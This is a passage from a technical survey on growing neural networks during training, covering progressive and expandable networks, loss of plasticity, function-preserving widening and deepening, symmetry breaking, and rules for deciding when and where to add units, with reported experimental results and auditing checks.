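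An auditor could use either measure to decide which old features to examine first. But a low score doesn't prove that a feature is safe to ignore. Fisher sensitivity measures the effect of small changes, averaged over ordinary play, so it can miss a feature that matters only in a rare situation.

### Retraining and splitting units instead

Dynamically Expandable Networks (DEN) neither freeze everything nor add a whole column for each task. In *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks* (2017), Yoon, Yang and colleagues describe a procedure for each new task:

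1. Fit a new output to the existing top-layer features, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Trace the remaining connections back through the network and retrain only the units they reach.
2. If the loss is still above a threshold, add a set number of units to every layer. A penalty on each new unit's weights as a group removes the units that the task doesn't need.
3. Measure how far each old unit's incoming weights have moved during the task. If the distance exceeds a second threshold, split the unit into two copies, so that the old and new tasks can each have a suitable version, and train again.

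The program also gives each unit a timestamp, the number of the task for which it was added. When the network performs task 3, it uses only units with timestamps up to 3. This again requires knowing the task.

On datasets of handwritten digits, everyday objects and animals, DEN performed about as well as a collection of separate networks while using 18.0%, 60.3% and 11.9% of their capacity, respectively. It also did better than Yoon and colleagues' own implementation of progressive networks on all three datasets. In a test on the digits, accuracy on the first, fourth and seventh tasks did not noticeably decline as training continued. The survey *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes expansion on demand as a significant improvement on progressive networks.

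The timestamps give an auditor a partial lineage by recording when each unit was added. But DEN doesn't keep the exact guarantee that old outputs stay the same, because old tasks still use units that later tasks have retrained. The drift threshold only partly controls this, since DEN compares a unit's weights only with those at the end of the previous task. DEN never splits a unit that moves by 90% of the threshold in the same direction on each of ten tasks, even though the unit ends up nine times the threshold from where it started. Stable accuracy on a test set is good evidence that such drift did little harm on that set, but it doesn't prove that the old outputs stayed the same.

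### Loss of plasticity

Freezing protects old tasks, but a network must also remain able to learn. Kong and Sutton studied this in August 2026, in the scrambled-image experiment where growing networks lost accuracy if they had frozen units but not if they were fully trainable. Each network received one image at a time and updated its weights after each. Kong and Sutton also counted dead units, which output zero for every image in a sample and so receive no gradient.

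The share of dead units rose steadily in both kinds of growing network. In the frozen version, new units often died before their weights froze, so the network permanently kept units that did nothing. The fully trainable version lost no accuracy as its share of dead units rose. Kong and Sutton think the steady supply of new random units made up for the dead ones. A rising share of dead units is therefore not a reliable sign that a growing network has stopped learning.

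They also tested elastic networks, which at the start of each task remove every unit that appears dead on a random 5% of the images. Versions that added one, two or three units per task all stayed accurate. Their size eventually levelled off, with almost no dead units. On the scrambled digits, doubling the number of units added per task roughly doubled the final size. The main patterns also appeared with 40,000 images per task and with pictures of clothing.

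In these experiments, Kong and Sutton measured accuracy only on the task the network was currently learning, so a network could score well throughout and still forget every earlier task. The tasks also change abruptly, which may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that this loss matters less when the environment changes gradually.

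Growth doesn't always preserve plasticity in larger networks. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) added units to image classifiers without freezing anything. These units were active almost immediately but were slow to become useful because they received much weaker gradients than the old ones. Lillo and Cheney then reassigned the class labels and gave each network 2,400 training steps to adapt. Networks that had grown only in their final classifying layers adapted faster than fixed ones at first, but both ended at about 51% accuracy. Networks that had grown throughout reached 41.9%, compared with 46.2% for a network pruned to the same proportion of its units. The full-size fixed network reached 51.3%, but it is a less fair comparison because it had more active units. Lillo and Cheney conclude that growth works best when new units have time to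 settle in before the next change.

### What freezing guarantees

A frozen column always produces the same output for a given input, so its test results remain valid, unlike those of a fixed-size network that is still training.

The guarantee depends on the one-way connections as well as the freezing. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. These matrices feed into the calculations that produce the old outputs, so the outputs change even though the original weights don't. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter language model on mathematical text, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

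Leaving even one shared part trainable can cause a lot of forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models in turn and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings (the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens) of tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. Forgetting increased 23-fold when they used LoRA but let the output layer train. An auditor told that "the old weights are frozen" should therefore ask whether any trainable part lies between the input and the old output. In a progressive network, a shared image encoder that kept training would be enough to break the guarantee against forgetting.

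Even a complete guarantee for the old columns doesn't cover the new one. Suppose column 1 has two features, u and v, in its last hidden layer, and its output is u. Testing column 1's output then reveals nothing about v. If column 2 has a layer above these features, that layer can give v a weight of 10, and column 2's behaviour then depends on a feature that the earlier tests couldn't check. Real networks contain features like this. In the first layer of one Pong column, Rusu and colleagues found that only one of the eight feature maps had any real effect on play, yet the lateral connections passed all eight to the next column.

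The old features also respond to new inputs. When the second task is Boxing, the Pong column processes Boxing screens and passes its hidden activations to the second column. Those activations are reproducible, but nobody examined them when testing the Pong column on Pong. An auditor therefore has to test the second column as a new network on its own task, with the old column attached.

Malagón and colleagues' alternative, CompoNet, reduces the first of these problems. Each new module receives only the final outputs of earlier modules, not their hidden features, so it has no access to something like v. CompoNet matched or beat the saved copies in all three task sequences tested, and its parameter count grows linearly. But the old modules still process unfamiliar inputs, and the new module can still combine their outputs in ways that no earlier test covered.

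Frozen columns also keep their faults, as frozen units do in cascade-correlation. If an auditor finds a serious flaw in column 1 after engineers have added nine more columns, repairing it changes an input to all nine. The engineers can either leave the flaw or fix it and retest every later column.

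## Enlarging a network without changing its output

Function-preserving growth gives the new weights starting values that keep the network's output the same on every input. Training then continues on all the weights, whereas freezing holds some of them fixed.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced the idea to deep learning in *Net2Net* (2015), with one operation that widens a network and another that deepens it. They point out that the enlarged network avoids the period of poor performance that usually follows when untrained parts are added to a trained network. Training it also doesn't require freezing the old weights to protect them from the new ones.

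### Copying a unit or inserting a layer

To widen a layer, the program copies an existing unit along with its incoming weights, then divides the outgoing weight among the copies. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.8, so it contributes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 0.4 contribute 0.6 each, for the same total of 1.2. This works for every input because copies with the same incoming weights always have the same activation.

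Net2Net picks the units to copy at random and may pick one several times, so it divides each outgoing weight by the number of copies, counting the original. Some layers use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using averages over the training batch and then multiplies them by a learned factor. A copy in such a layer must also take the original unit's learned factor.

To deepen a network, Net2Net inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity, so each unit receives one value from the layer below. This works with ReLU, the function max(0, x), because the values leaving the layer below are already zero or positive and a second pass doesn't change them. It fails with the sigmoid, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, because a second pass does change the values. An input of 0 becomes 0.5 after one pass and about 0.62 after two. If the new layer uses batch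 normalisation, the program also has to run training data through the network to find the settings that cancel the normalisation.

Chen and colleagues tested both operations on image classifiers. They trained a narrow network, in which most layers had 30% of the usual parameters, and widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training batches, while the same architecture needed roughly 2 million more when it started from random weights. This comparison leaves out the narrow network's training, since the aim was to reuse networks that engineers had already trained. They also grew a larger model that set a record of 78.5% on their ImageNet validation set, but they never trained that model from scratch, so it isn't clear how much the growth contributed to the record.

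### Transformers and normalisation

In *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, Gesmundo and Maile (2023) describe six ways to enlarge a transformer and prove that each preserves the output exactly. The methods initialize certain new weights to zero instead of copying units. A new MLP neuron can have any incoming weights if its outgoing weights are zero, and the same is true of a new attention head. A new layer adds nothing to the residual stream if its attention output weights, MLP output weights and MLP output bias are all zero. This works with any activation function because the residual stream carries the old vector past the new layer.

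Two of the six also require rescaling old weights. An attention head compares vectors of length k and divides the resulting scores by √k. Lengthening these vectors to k̂ would shrink the old scores, so Gesmundo and Maile multiply the old key weights (which produce one of the two compared vectors) by √(k̂/k).

Widening the residual stream changes the output of RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square (RMS). The vector (3, 4) has an RMS of √(25/2) = 3.54, but adding two zeros lowers it to √(25/4) = 2.5, so the first entry after normalisation rises from 0.85 to 1.2. Multiplying the layer's learned scaling factors by √(2/4) = 0.71 restores it to 0.85.

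LayerNorm is harder to handle because it subtracts the mean before rescaling. The entries of (3, 4) differ from their mean by −0.5 and +0.5. Adding two zeros gives (3, 4, 0, 0), whose mean is 1.75, so the same two entries now differ from the mean by 1.25 and 2.25. No fixed rescaling can undo this change for every input. Copying every entry an equal number of times avoids the problem, since (3, 4, 3, 4) has the same mean and spread as (3, 4). But if the new width isn't a multiple of the old one, some entries have more copies than others and the mean can shift. Gesmundo and Maile say that two earlier methods only nearly preserve a network's function when it uses LayerNorm. Their paper contains proofs but no training results, so it doesn't establish how well the enlarged transformers learn.

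### Why copies stay identical

An exact copy can be useless. Let copy i have incoming weights wᵢ, activation aᵢ = f(wᵢ·x) and outgoing weight vᵢ, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the sum that the copies feed into. The gradients are

∂L/∂vᵢ = δ · aᵢ

∂L/∂wᵢ = δ · vᵢ · f′(wᵢ·x) · x

After an even split, every term in the gradient is the same for both copies, so they receive equal updates and stay identical throughout training. Together they can compute only what one unit could. Removing one copy also removes only half of the original unit's contribution, which complicates ablation.

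Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this the "symmetry lock" in *SPARKLING* and show that it also holds for Adam and for Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole.

One remedy is to split the outgoing weight unevenly. With outgoing weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the copies contribute 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the output is unchanged. In the second equation, the gradient for each copy's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight vᵢ, so the two gradients are in the ratio 3 to 1. Under plain gradient descent, the first copy's incoming weights move three times as far as the second's, and the copies separate immediately.

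Adam weakens this remedy. For each weight, it stores a running average m of recent gradients and another, s, of their squares. Without some smaller terms, the change in the weight is

step = −η · m / (√s + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient is three times as large, m and √s both triple and the step hardly changes. Two copies with steady gradients of 0.03 and 0.01 would both move by about η.

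The copies eventually separate, because the 3 to 1 ratio changes as the outgoing weights train and Adam's averages take time to adjust. The outgoing weights can also come to have different signs, for example if both fall by 0.25, from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.35 and −0.05. The gradients of the copies' incoming weights then point in opposite directions, and Adam soon moves the copies apart.

### Noise, zeros and uneven splits

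Chen and colleagues' own remedy was to add a little noise to every copy except the first, so growth preserves the output only approximately. They considered noise unnecessary with dropout, which switches off units at random during training, because dropout already treats the copies differently. A later variant adds equal and opposite noise to two copies so that the effects cancel in the output.

Starting a new unit with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights avoids the symmetry. The incoming weights get no gradient at the first step because the outgoing weights vᵢ are zero. The outgoing weights get a gradient if the unit is active, so they move away from zero and the incoming weights can start learning at the next step. If all the weights and the bias start at zero, both gradients are zero and a ReLU unit never learns.

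Yu and colleagues compared several of these options in language-model pretraining. Their main model was a mixture-of-experts transformer with 2.5 billion parameters, about 0.5 billion of them active for each token. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, doubled each expert's hidden layer from 512 to 1,024 units, and then trained it on another 100 billion tokens.

| Treatment | Final loss |
|---|---|
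| Never widened | 2.3673 |
| Even copies | 2.3276 |
| Copies with opposite noise | 2.3256 |
| Copies split in random proportions | 2.3234 |
| Copies split 1 to 2 | 2.3180 |
| Zero incoming weights, copied outgoing weights | 2.3165 |
| SPARKLING, the authors' full method | 2.3153 |
| Full width from the start | 2.3096 |

Opposite noise helped very little, while a fixed 1 to 2 split helped more than one might expect from the argument about Adam. Starting with zeros did better than any of the simple copying methods, and SPARKLING improved on it by only 0.0012. The table has one figure per method and no spread across repeated runs, so differences this small may not be reliable.

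The result for even copies is surprising. If the copies had stayed identical, as the algebra predicts, the widened network could have computed only what the small one could, and its loss should have ended up near 2.3673. Instead, the network closed about two thirds of the gap to the full-width model. The change in effective step size from widening might explain some of this, but rounding errors or other small numerical differences may also have partly separated the copies.

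### Optimiser state and learning rate

SPARKLING starts with even copies and breaks the symmetry through the optimiser, so the output doesn't have to change at the growth step. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. Copying these to the new weights, or resetting them for every weight, gives both copies the same updates, so they stay identical. Yu and colleagues keep the averages for the old weights and reset them only for the new ones. The same gradient then produces different steps, because the old copy's running average of gradients, m, reflects many batches and the new copy's reflects only the latest.

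In their experiments, the network recovered more slowly and ended with a higher loss under both symmetric treatments. Rescaling the stored averages to match the rescaled weights gave no further benefit.

Researchers recommend different learning rates after growth. Chen and colleagues recommend starting at about a tenth of the small network's initial rate, because the enlarged network is already well into training. Yu and colleagues leave the old weights on their original declining schedule but briefly raise the rate for the new weights, to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps. The two recommendations differ less than they appear to, because a declining schedule is already well below its peak by the middle of training. Raising the rate for all weights gave a final loss of 2.3193, while making the rate decline 25% faster, combined with an uneven split, gave 2.3307.

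SPARKLING also keeps the typical size of activations constant. When every unit has exactly one copy, this requires the same halving as in Net2Net. When the new weights are random or zero, it requires multiplying the weights by 1/√2, which changes the output immediately. Yu and colleagues found that this scaling made the initial jump in loss larger but the final loss lower, though only by 0.0008 for the zero start in the table.

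Widening the experts, the residual stream, or both with the full method saved 20%, 25% and 35% of the training compute, respectively, compared with training at full width throughout. The final loss was slightly worse, by 0.006 to 0.019, but the average score on 12 standard tests was 0.7 to 1.7 points higher. A single arithmetic test accounts for more than half of that gain in all three settings, and over 90% for the wider stream, so the higher average is weak evidence that grown models are better in general.

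### Does the output need to stay the same?

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) found in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* that preserving the output exactly isn't necessary. Their method multiplies all the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and then adds noise everywhere. This changes the output, but the enlarged model gets back to the small model's loss within a few steps. The method consistently beat Net2Net in language models of up to 610 million parameters.

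The benefit over training from scratch was most reliable when the model doubled in parameters, and it shrank with longer training. Mallik and colleagues don't count the compute used to train the small model, so their savings aren't comparable with SPARKLING's. They also assume that engineers have only the small model's weights, so they couldn't test methods that keep the optimiser state for those weights.

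Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, found that no single method was always best for doubling the width of a model with 8.5 million parameters. Copying the old model evenly, along with its optimiser state, did best in every 16-step run and in the completed 128-step runs with shuffled data and dropout. In 128-step runs without shuffling or dropout, keeping the old model in one half of the new width and leaving the other half dormant at first worked best.

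Dropout may explain the difference, since it helps copies to separate, but Unlu changed the data order at the same time and so can't isolate dropout's effect. The longest run also covered only about 1.6 million tokens after growth, compared with 100 billion in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Such short runs probably measure how much the growth step disrupts the network more than how well the network eventually uses the extra width.

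### New units that never activate

A ReLU unit can become inactive, like the dead units in Kong and Sutton's networks. If it outputs zero on every training example, it receives no gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, it then stays inactive because its inputs never change. In a deeper network, changes in earlier layers might make it active again.

Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion* that this often happens to new units. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on two image datasets, doubled the hidden units and trained for five more epochs. The table compares ordinary random weights, the Shared-Weights Extender and Firefly, an earlier method that tests many candidate changes and keeps those that seem most likely to reduce the loss.

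| Dataset and hidden units | Random weights | Firefly | Shared-Weights Extender |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20 to 40 | 81.7% inactive | 6.7% | 0% |
| MNIST, 40 to 80 | 93.2% | 65.8% | 0% |
| MNIST, 60 to 120 | 92.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST, 20 to 40 | 43.3% | 23.3% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST, 40 to 80 | 46.7% | 38.3% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST, 60 to 120 | 52.2% | 42.8% | 0% |

A plausible reason is that a random unit initially adds error to a trained network, and training can remove that error quickly by switching the unit off. Rescaling the weights to keep their overall size constant still left at least 90% of the new units inactive on MNIST.

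The Shared-Weights Extender links each new unit to the existing units in its layer:

1. Give the new unit zero outgoing weights. For each existing unit, create a set of coupling weights that start at zero.
2. Add the coupling weights to the new unit's incoming weights and subtract them from those of the existing unit.
3. Train only the coupling weights and the next layer for one forward and backward pass.
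4. Merge the coupling weights into the ordinary weights and resume normal training.

Chatzis and colleagues describe this as each existing unit donating a small part of its activation. During the single pass, the new unit's outgoing weights are still zero, so the coupling weights receive gradients only through the existing units. Each existing unit therefore takes, in effect, an ordinary training step, and the new unit moves by the negative of the sum of those steps. These updates don't explain why the new unit then stays active.

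Active units didn't always make the network more accurate. In tests that repeatedly grew a network with one hidden layer, the method reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, while a fixed network of the same final size reached 53.9%. On FashionMNIST, the method reached 84.8% and the fixed network reached 85.8%. Units probably become permanently inactive less often in language models like those of Unlu and of Yu and colleagues, which use a smooth activation function called SwiGLU instead of ReLU.

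### Checking a growth step

An auditor can check whether growth changed a network's output by running the same inputs through the network just before and just after growth, with dropout off. If the growth rule should preserve the output exactly, any difference beyond rounding error points to a mistake, such as failing to rescale an RMSNorm layer. Other rules, including many that copy whole layers, deliberately change the output, so a jump in loss is normal. The size of the jump is also a poor predictor of the final loss. Yu and colleagues found that, when incoming weights were random, copying the outgoing weights caused a larger jump than setting them to zero but led to a lower final loss.

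Locked copies cause no jump because they leave the output unchanged. To find them, an auditor needs a lineage, which makes it possible to measure the distance between the weights of matching copies at later checkpoints. Unlu uses a related score, the share of an update's squared size that separates the copies. It is 0 if two copies take the same step, 0.5 if only one of them moves, and 1 if they take equal steps in opposite directions. In the short runs, the copies that stayed together did best, so a higher score wasn't always better.

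The auditor can count inactive units by checking which new units output zero on every input in a large, varied sample. With a small sample, the count could wrongly include units that respond only to something rare. Experiments by Kong and Sutton and by Lillo and Cheney showed that the count is only a rough guide to how useful the new units are. Ablating the new units as a group at several checkpoints after growth would measure how much the network has come to depend on them.

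## Deciding when and where to add units or layers

Yu and colleagues widened their model at a point they had chosen before training. A growth rule can instead use a measurement taken during training to decide when to grow the network, where to grow it, or both. The measurement might be whether the loss has stopped falling, the gradients of trial units, or an estimate of how much error each part of the network causes.

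### Growing when progress stalls

The oldest trigger for growth is a stalled loss. Ash's method and cascade-correlation both use it, with a patience setting for how many epochs without progress count as a stall. Świderski and Jastrzębska (2025), in *Data Classification with Dynamically Growing and Shrinking Neural Networks*, make a similar check after each block of epochs. They warn that if changes come too often, no architecture gets fully trained, and if they come too rarely, training wastes time in local minima. A stall doesn't prove that the network is too small, since a badly chosen learning rate can also cause one.

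Nor does a stalled loss indicate where to grow. Świderski and Jastrzębska find a place by trial, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. A move here adds a layer somewhere or removes one. The program makes a candidate move, follows it with several random ones, trains the resulting network on a simulation dataset and records its accuracy. It then chooses which move to explore next by the score

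Q + C √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average accuracy after that move, N is how often the program has examined the current structure, and n is how often it has tried the move. The second term favours moves it has rarely tried, and C sets how strongly. When a time limit expires, the program makes one change to the real network.

De Lambilly and Duffner's method prunes weights throughout training. They use the network's size to decide when to grow it, because the pruning always settled later than the prediction loss. Their program grows the network when the number of weights in use is less than 5% below its average over the last ten epochs. If that average is 200,000, the program waits when 180,000 weights are in use and grows the network when 192,000 are.

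### Using gradients to choose units and layers

Firefly (Wu et al., 2020) creates candidate units by splitting existing ones and adding random new ones. It trains the random units for a few steps to reduce the loss, then keeps the most promising candidates. When the candidates come from different layers, this choice also determines where the network grows.

GradMax, the method of Evci and colleagues, looks for units that will learn quickly, even if they don't reduce the loss immediately. The reasoning is that, for a sufficiently smooth loss, the drop that one gradient step guarantees grows with the square of the gradient's length. New units start with zero incoming weights, so the output stays the same, and the program picks the outgoing weights that give the incoming ones the largest gradient. It needs the matrix

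M = average of δhᵀ

where h holds the activations that feed the new units, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the summed inputs of the layer after them. A new unit with outgoing weights u has an incoming gradient of uᵀM.

The best u comes from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value. If M has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, connecting the new unit to the first unit of the next layer gives a gradient of length 3, while connecting it to the second gives a gradient of length 1.

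The singular values could also be used to decide when and where to grow, but Evci and colleagues left this for later work. They kept the schedule fixed to compare starting weights fairly. In tests where one network learned to imitate another, GradMax's advantage over random new units lasted more than 500 training steps. On the larger of the two test problems, GradMax matched a full-size network trained from scratch.

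Chatzis and colleagues use gradients only to decide where to add units. They insert temporary probe units in every layer and calculate whether making each one more active would lower the loss. Each probe that would lower the loss counts as a vote for its layer, and they divide the new units among the layers in proportion to the votes. A layer with 30 of 40 votes gets three quarters of the new units.

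Choosing the layer by vote gave only slightly higher accuracy than choosing it at random. In networks with three hidden layers on CIFAR-100, voting reached 56.4% accuracy and random placement reached 56.1%, while a fixed network of the final size reached 49.6%. Voting therefore accounted for only 0.3 points of the 6.8-point gain over the fixed network. Across four image datasets, voting beat random placement by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and only the largest difference, on CIFAR-10, exceeded the spread between runs.

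### TINY: fitting new units to the remaining error

GradMax doesn't ask whether the existing weights could make the same improvement by themselves. TINY, introduced by Verbockhaven and colleagues in 2024, first subtracts what they could do and fits new units to the rest. Mounir, Douka and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, use an adapted version with these steps:

1. For each training example, find the change in the layer's output that would reduce the loss fastest.
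2. Find the change to the existing weights that comes closest to producing all these output changes at once.
3. Subtract what this weight change would achieve from the desired changes. The remainder is the layer's "expressivity bottleneck".
4. Measure, over the training set, how the remainder varies with the inputs available to new units.
5. Apply an SVD to these measurements. It returns candidate units, ranked by how much each should reduce the loss.
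6. Keep every candidate whose singular value is at least 10% of the largest.
7. Multiply the new units' weights by 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, whichever gives the lowest loss on training batches withheld from the earlier steps. If 0 is best, add nothing.

Suppose a layer's only input is 1 on both of two examples, and the loss would fall if the layer's output rose by 1 on the first example and fell by 1 on the second. Any change to the layer's weights moves both outputs by the same amount, so the best change is none, and the whole desired change is left as the remainder. A new unit can supply it only by using information from earlier in the network that differs between the two examples.

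In step 6, if the singular values were 8, 3, 0.9 and 0.5, the threshold would be 0.8 and the program would keep three candidates. The original method used an absolute threshold, but on Mounir and colleagues' data that threshold was either above all of a network's singular values or below all of them.

### Inserting a layer where the estimated error is largest

In July 2026, a method for depth growth borrowed its placement rule from engineering simulations, which use a finer grid wherever the estimated error is large. Krishnanunni, Scott and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation*, start from a network in which each layer adds a small change to a running vector x:

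x ← x + h σ(Wx + b)

Here σ is the activation function and h is the distance to the next layer. As the layers get closer together, this approaches a differential equation whose weights vary continuously with depth. Choosing those weights to minimise the loss is an optimal control problem.

The real network stores weights only at its layers and draws a straight line between each neighbouring pair. If the ideal weights follow a curve, the straight line causes an error. Krishnanunni and colleagues prove that the resulting gap in loss is at most the sum of one term for each interval between layers, plus a remainder. In simplified notation, the term for interval n is

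Eₙ = ½ (cʷsʷ + cᵇsᵇ)

with one product for the weights and one for the biases. The factor s measures how sensitive the loss is to the parameters in that interval. The factor c is at most h³/8 times the largest second derivative of the parameters, so it is large where they curve sharply. Halving an interval divides c by eight in each half. If the curvature and sensitivity stay the same, the two halves together contribute a quarter of the old error.

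The program trains a network with three hidden layers, freezes its input and output layers, and calculates Eₙ for each interval. It inserts a layer in the middle of the worst interval, with weights halfway between those of its neighbours, and trains again. It repeats these steps until the validation loss stops improving or the network reaches a preset depth. In practice, Eₙ is an estimate and not a strict bound, because the program ignores the remainder, approximates the curvature from neighbouring layers, and uses the network with the best validation loss, although the theorem assumes a minimum of the training loss.

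Krishnanunni and colleagues tested the method on a function of two variables and on a fluid problem in which the network reconstructs the initial state of a flow from ten later measurements.

| Method | Function: test error, time | Fluid: test error, time |
|---|---|---|
| Insert where estimated error is largest | 0.000009, 46 min | 0.161, 9 min |
| Fixed network of the same final depth | 0.000038, 9 min | 0.166, 3 min |
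| Net2Net deepening | 0.000077, 4.5 min | 0.171, 2 min |
| Insert where estimated error is smallest | 0.000094, 5 min | 0.170, 1 min |

The paper calls the last method "random layer insertion", but its appendix defines it as choosing the interval with the smallest estimated error. The comparison therefore shows that the best-ranked place beats the worst-ranked one, but doesn't test it against a random one. The fixed and Net2Net networks also used conventional layers without interpolated weights, so some of the improvement may come from the architecture. On the fluid problem, the new method's error was only 3% below the fixed network's, and training took three times as long.

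### Adding everywhere and removing later

De Lambilly and Duffner avoid choosing a place. In Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning, each growth step adds units to every layer and a new layer to the end of every block, and gradient descent then removes what the network doesn't need. Every weight has a gate that opens or closes at random on each forward pass, with a learned probability, and a closed gate sets the weight to zero. The loss is

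L = prediction loss + α × number of open gates

so training closes the gate of any weight that improves predictions by less than the penalty α. After 12 growth steps, a final phase of 200 epochs makes the penalty 50 times larger.

Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the networks averaged 92.2% accuracy with about 158,000 weights. Networks with the same starting layers that only pruned reached 91.6% and kept 697,000. On CIFAR-100, growing gave 66.6% with 180,000 weights, compared with 64.1% and 411,000 for pruning alone. De Lambilly and Duffner were surprised that growth led to smaller networks, and suggest that the added weights help training find more efficient solutions. They also list ART, a pruning method that reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 with about 37,000 weights, so growth isn't the only way to get a small, accurate network.

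### The Growth Path: a fixed budget for each layer

Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, use a rule that both adds and removes units and never reads the loss, the labels or a gradient. It gives every layer the same budget B of an imaginary nutrient, and the units compete for it. The M output units each start with B/M. Every unit then passes its whole supply down to the layer below, divided according to how much it uses each unit there:

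nᵢ = Σⱼ σⱼ · uᵢⱼ / Σₖ uₖⱼ, with uᵢⱼ = āᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|

Here nᵢ is the amount that unit i receives, σⱼ is the supply of unit j in the layer above, āᵢ is unit i's average activation, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. The sum over k covers all units in i's layer, so the shares from each unit j add to 1 and every layer receives exactly B.

For example, with a budget of 2 and two outputs, each output passes down 1, divided between two hidden units in proportion to how much it uses each. If the first output's uses of the hidden units are 0.6 and 0.2, it passes them 0.75 and 0.25. If the second output's uses are 0.9 and 0.1, it passes them 0.9 and 0.1. The hidden units receive totals of 1.65 and 0.35, which add up to 2.

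The program repeats this every 100 training updates and keeps a running average for each unit. A unit divides if its average is above 1.5 and dies if it is below 0.05. New units are exempt for their first 3,750 updates, when they learn at three times the usual rate. The rule depends indirectly on the loss, because ordinary training on the loss sets the weights the rule uses.

In the main experiment, Jin and Li trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five kinds of small greyscale image. They then switched to a stream of tasks in which digits and letters were common, characters from a historical Japanese script appeared in one task out of 20, and the other two kinds never returned. The table compares networks that used the Growth Path during this second phase with the same network trained in the ordinary way. The optimiser was either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD),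 the basic update rule applied to small batches.

| Optimiser and budget | Compute | Accuracy on common images | Accuracy on rare images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 100 | 60% | +1.16 points | +4.3 points |
| Adam, 50 | 24% | +1.01 | +0.8 |
| Adam, 25 | 12% | +0.54 | −3.5 |
| SGD, 100 | 77% | +0.31 | −1.5 |
| SGD, 50 | 31% | −0.05 | −5.0 |
| SGD, 25 | 15% | −0.85 | −11.7 |

With Adam, the Growth Path did better than the ordinary network on common images and used a fraction of the compute. With SGD, it mostly produced a smaller network that was less accurate on rare images. The difference is probably due to the ordinary network's poor performance with Adam, since over 90% of the units in its second and third hidden layers were inactive late in the stream. With SGD, the ordinary network reached 96.1% on common images, a point higher than the best Growth Path result with Adam.

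With Adam, the choice of units mattered. The gain disappeared when Jin and Li replayed the same number of deaths and divisions on randomly chosen units. With SGD, the rule beat random choice by only 0.02 points at a budget of 100 and 0.27 points at a budget of 50.

In a separate test, networks used the Growth Path from the start on a stream of 2,000 tasks. With Adam, they beat fixed networks of matched size by 0.8 to 1.6 points, though in most settings random replacement gave much of that gain. With SGD, they matched the fixed networks or did slightly worse. All these experiments used small perceptrons on MNIST-like images, and none compared the Growth Path with another growth method. Jin and Li note that attention heads would need their own definition of use.

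### Controls for a claim of benefit

A grown network can beat a fixed one for reasons unrelated to its growth rule. It may have ended up at a better size, so it should be compared with a fixed network of that size, trained from scratch. If the network also shrinks, a second comparison at its largest size is useful. Growth can also lengthen training, so the fixed network should get the same compute. Adding units or layers at random places tests whether the rule's choices matter, and repeated runs with different seeds show how much of the difference is due to chance. Jin and Li also tuned the fixed network's learning rate separately for each size, which avoids comparing a grown network with a badly trained one.

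| Experiment | Fixed network of the final size? | Random placement? | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradMax, imitation tests | Yes | No, places fixed in advance | 5 |
| Voting by probe units | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Optimal control | Same depth, different architecture | No, smallest estimated error | One figure reported |
| Autonomous pruning | No, same starting size | No, adds everywhere | 10 |
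| Growth Path | Yes | Yes, random choice of units | 5 |

Compute is harder to match. Jin and Li count parameters in use, which doesn't account for running time. Their program takes about 20% longer per training update than a fixed network with the same number of active units.

### TINY on brain recordings

In September 2026, Mounir and colleagues reported 34,596 training runs that tested TINY on electroencephalograms (EEG), which record electrical activity from the scalp. Participants imagined moving part of their body, and the networks had to identify which movement they had imagined. The 12 datasets covered between 4 and 109 people each.

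The experiments covered three kinds of convolutional network, which could add units every five epochs. ShallowFBCSPNet started with 8 filters and could grow to its published width of 40, and SCCNet could grow from 4 to 22. The growth code couldn't handle the third design, Deep4Net, so the researchers grew a simplified substitute and treated that comparison as exploratory. Each run lasted 200 epochs, with three seeds for each data split. The table gives the grown network's average score minus that of the published design.

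| Test data | ShallowFBCSPNet | SCCNet | Deep4Net substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same session | +2.9 points | +0.4 | −4.0 |
| Same person, new session | +2.8 | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| New person | +0.9 | −0.2 | −7.3 |

All the differences except SCCNet's +0.4 and −0.2 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The grown ShallowFBCSPNet also had 57% as many parameters as the published one, although it took 22 seconds to train instead of 14. But the standard deviation between seeds was typically 4.4 points for a single configuration, so the 2.9-point gain appears only in an average over 324 people.

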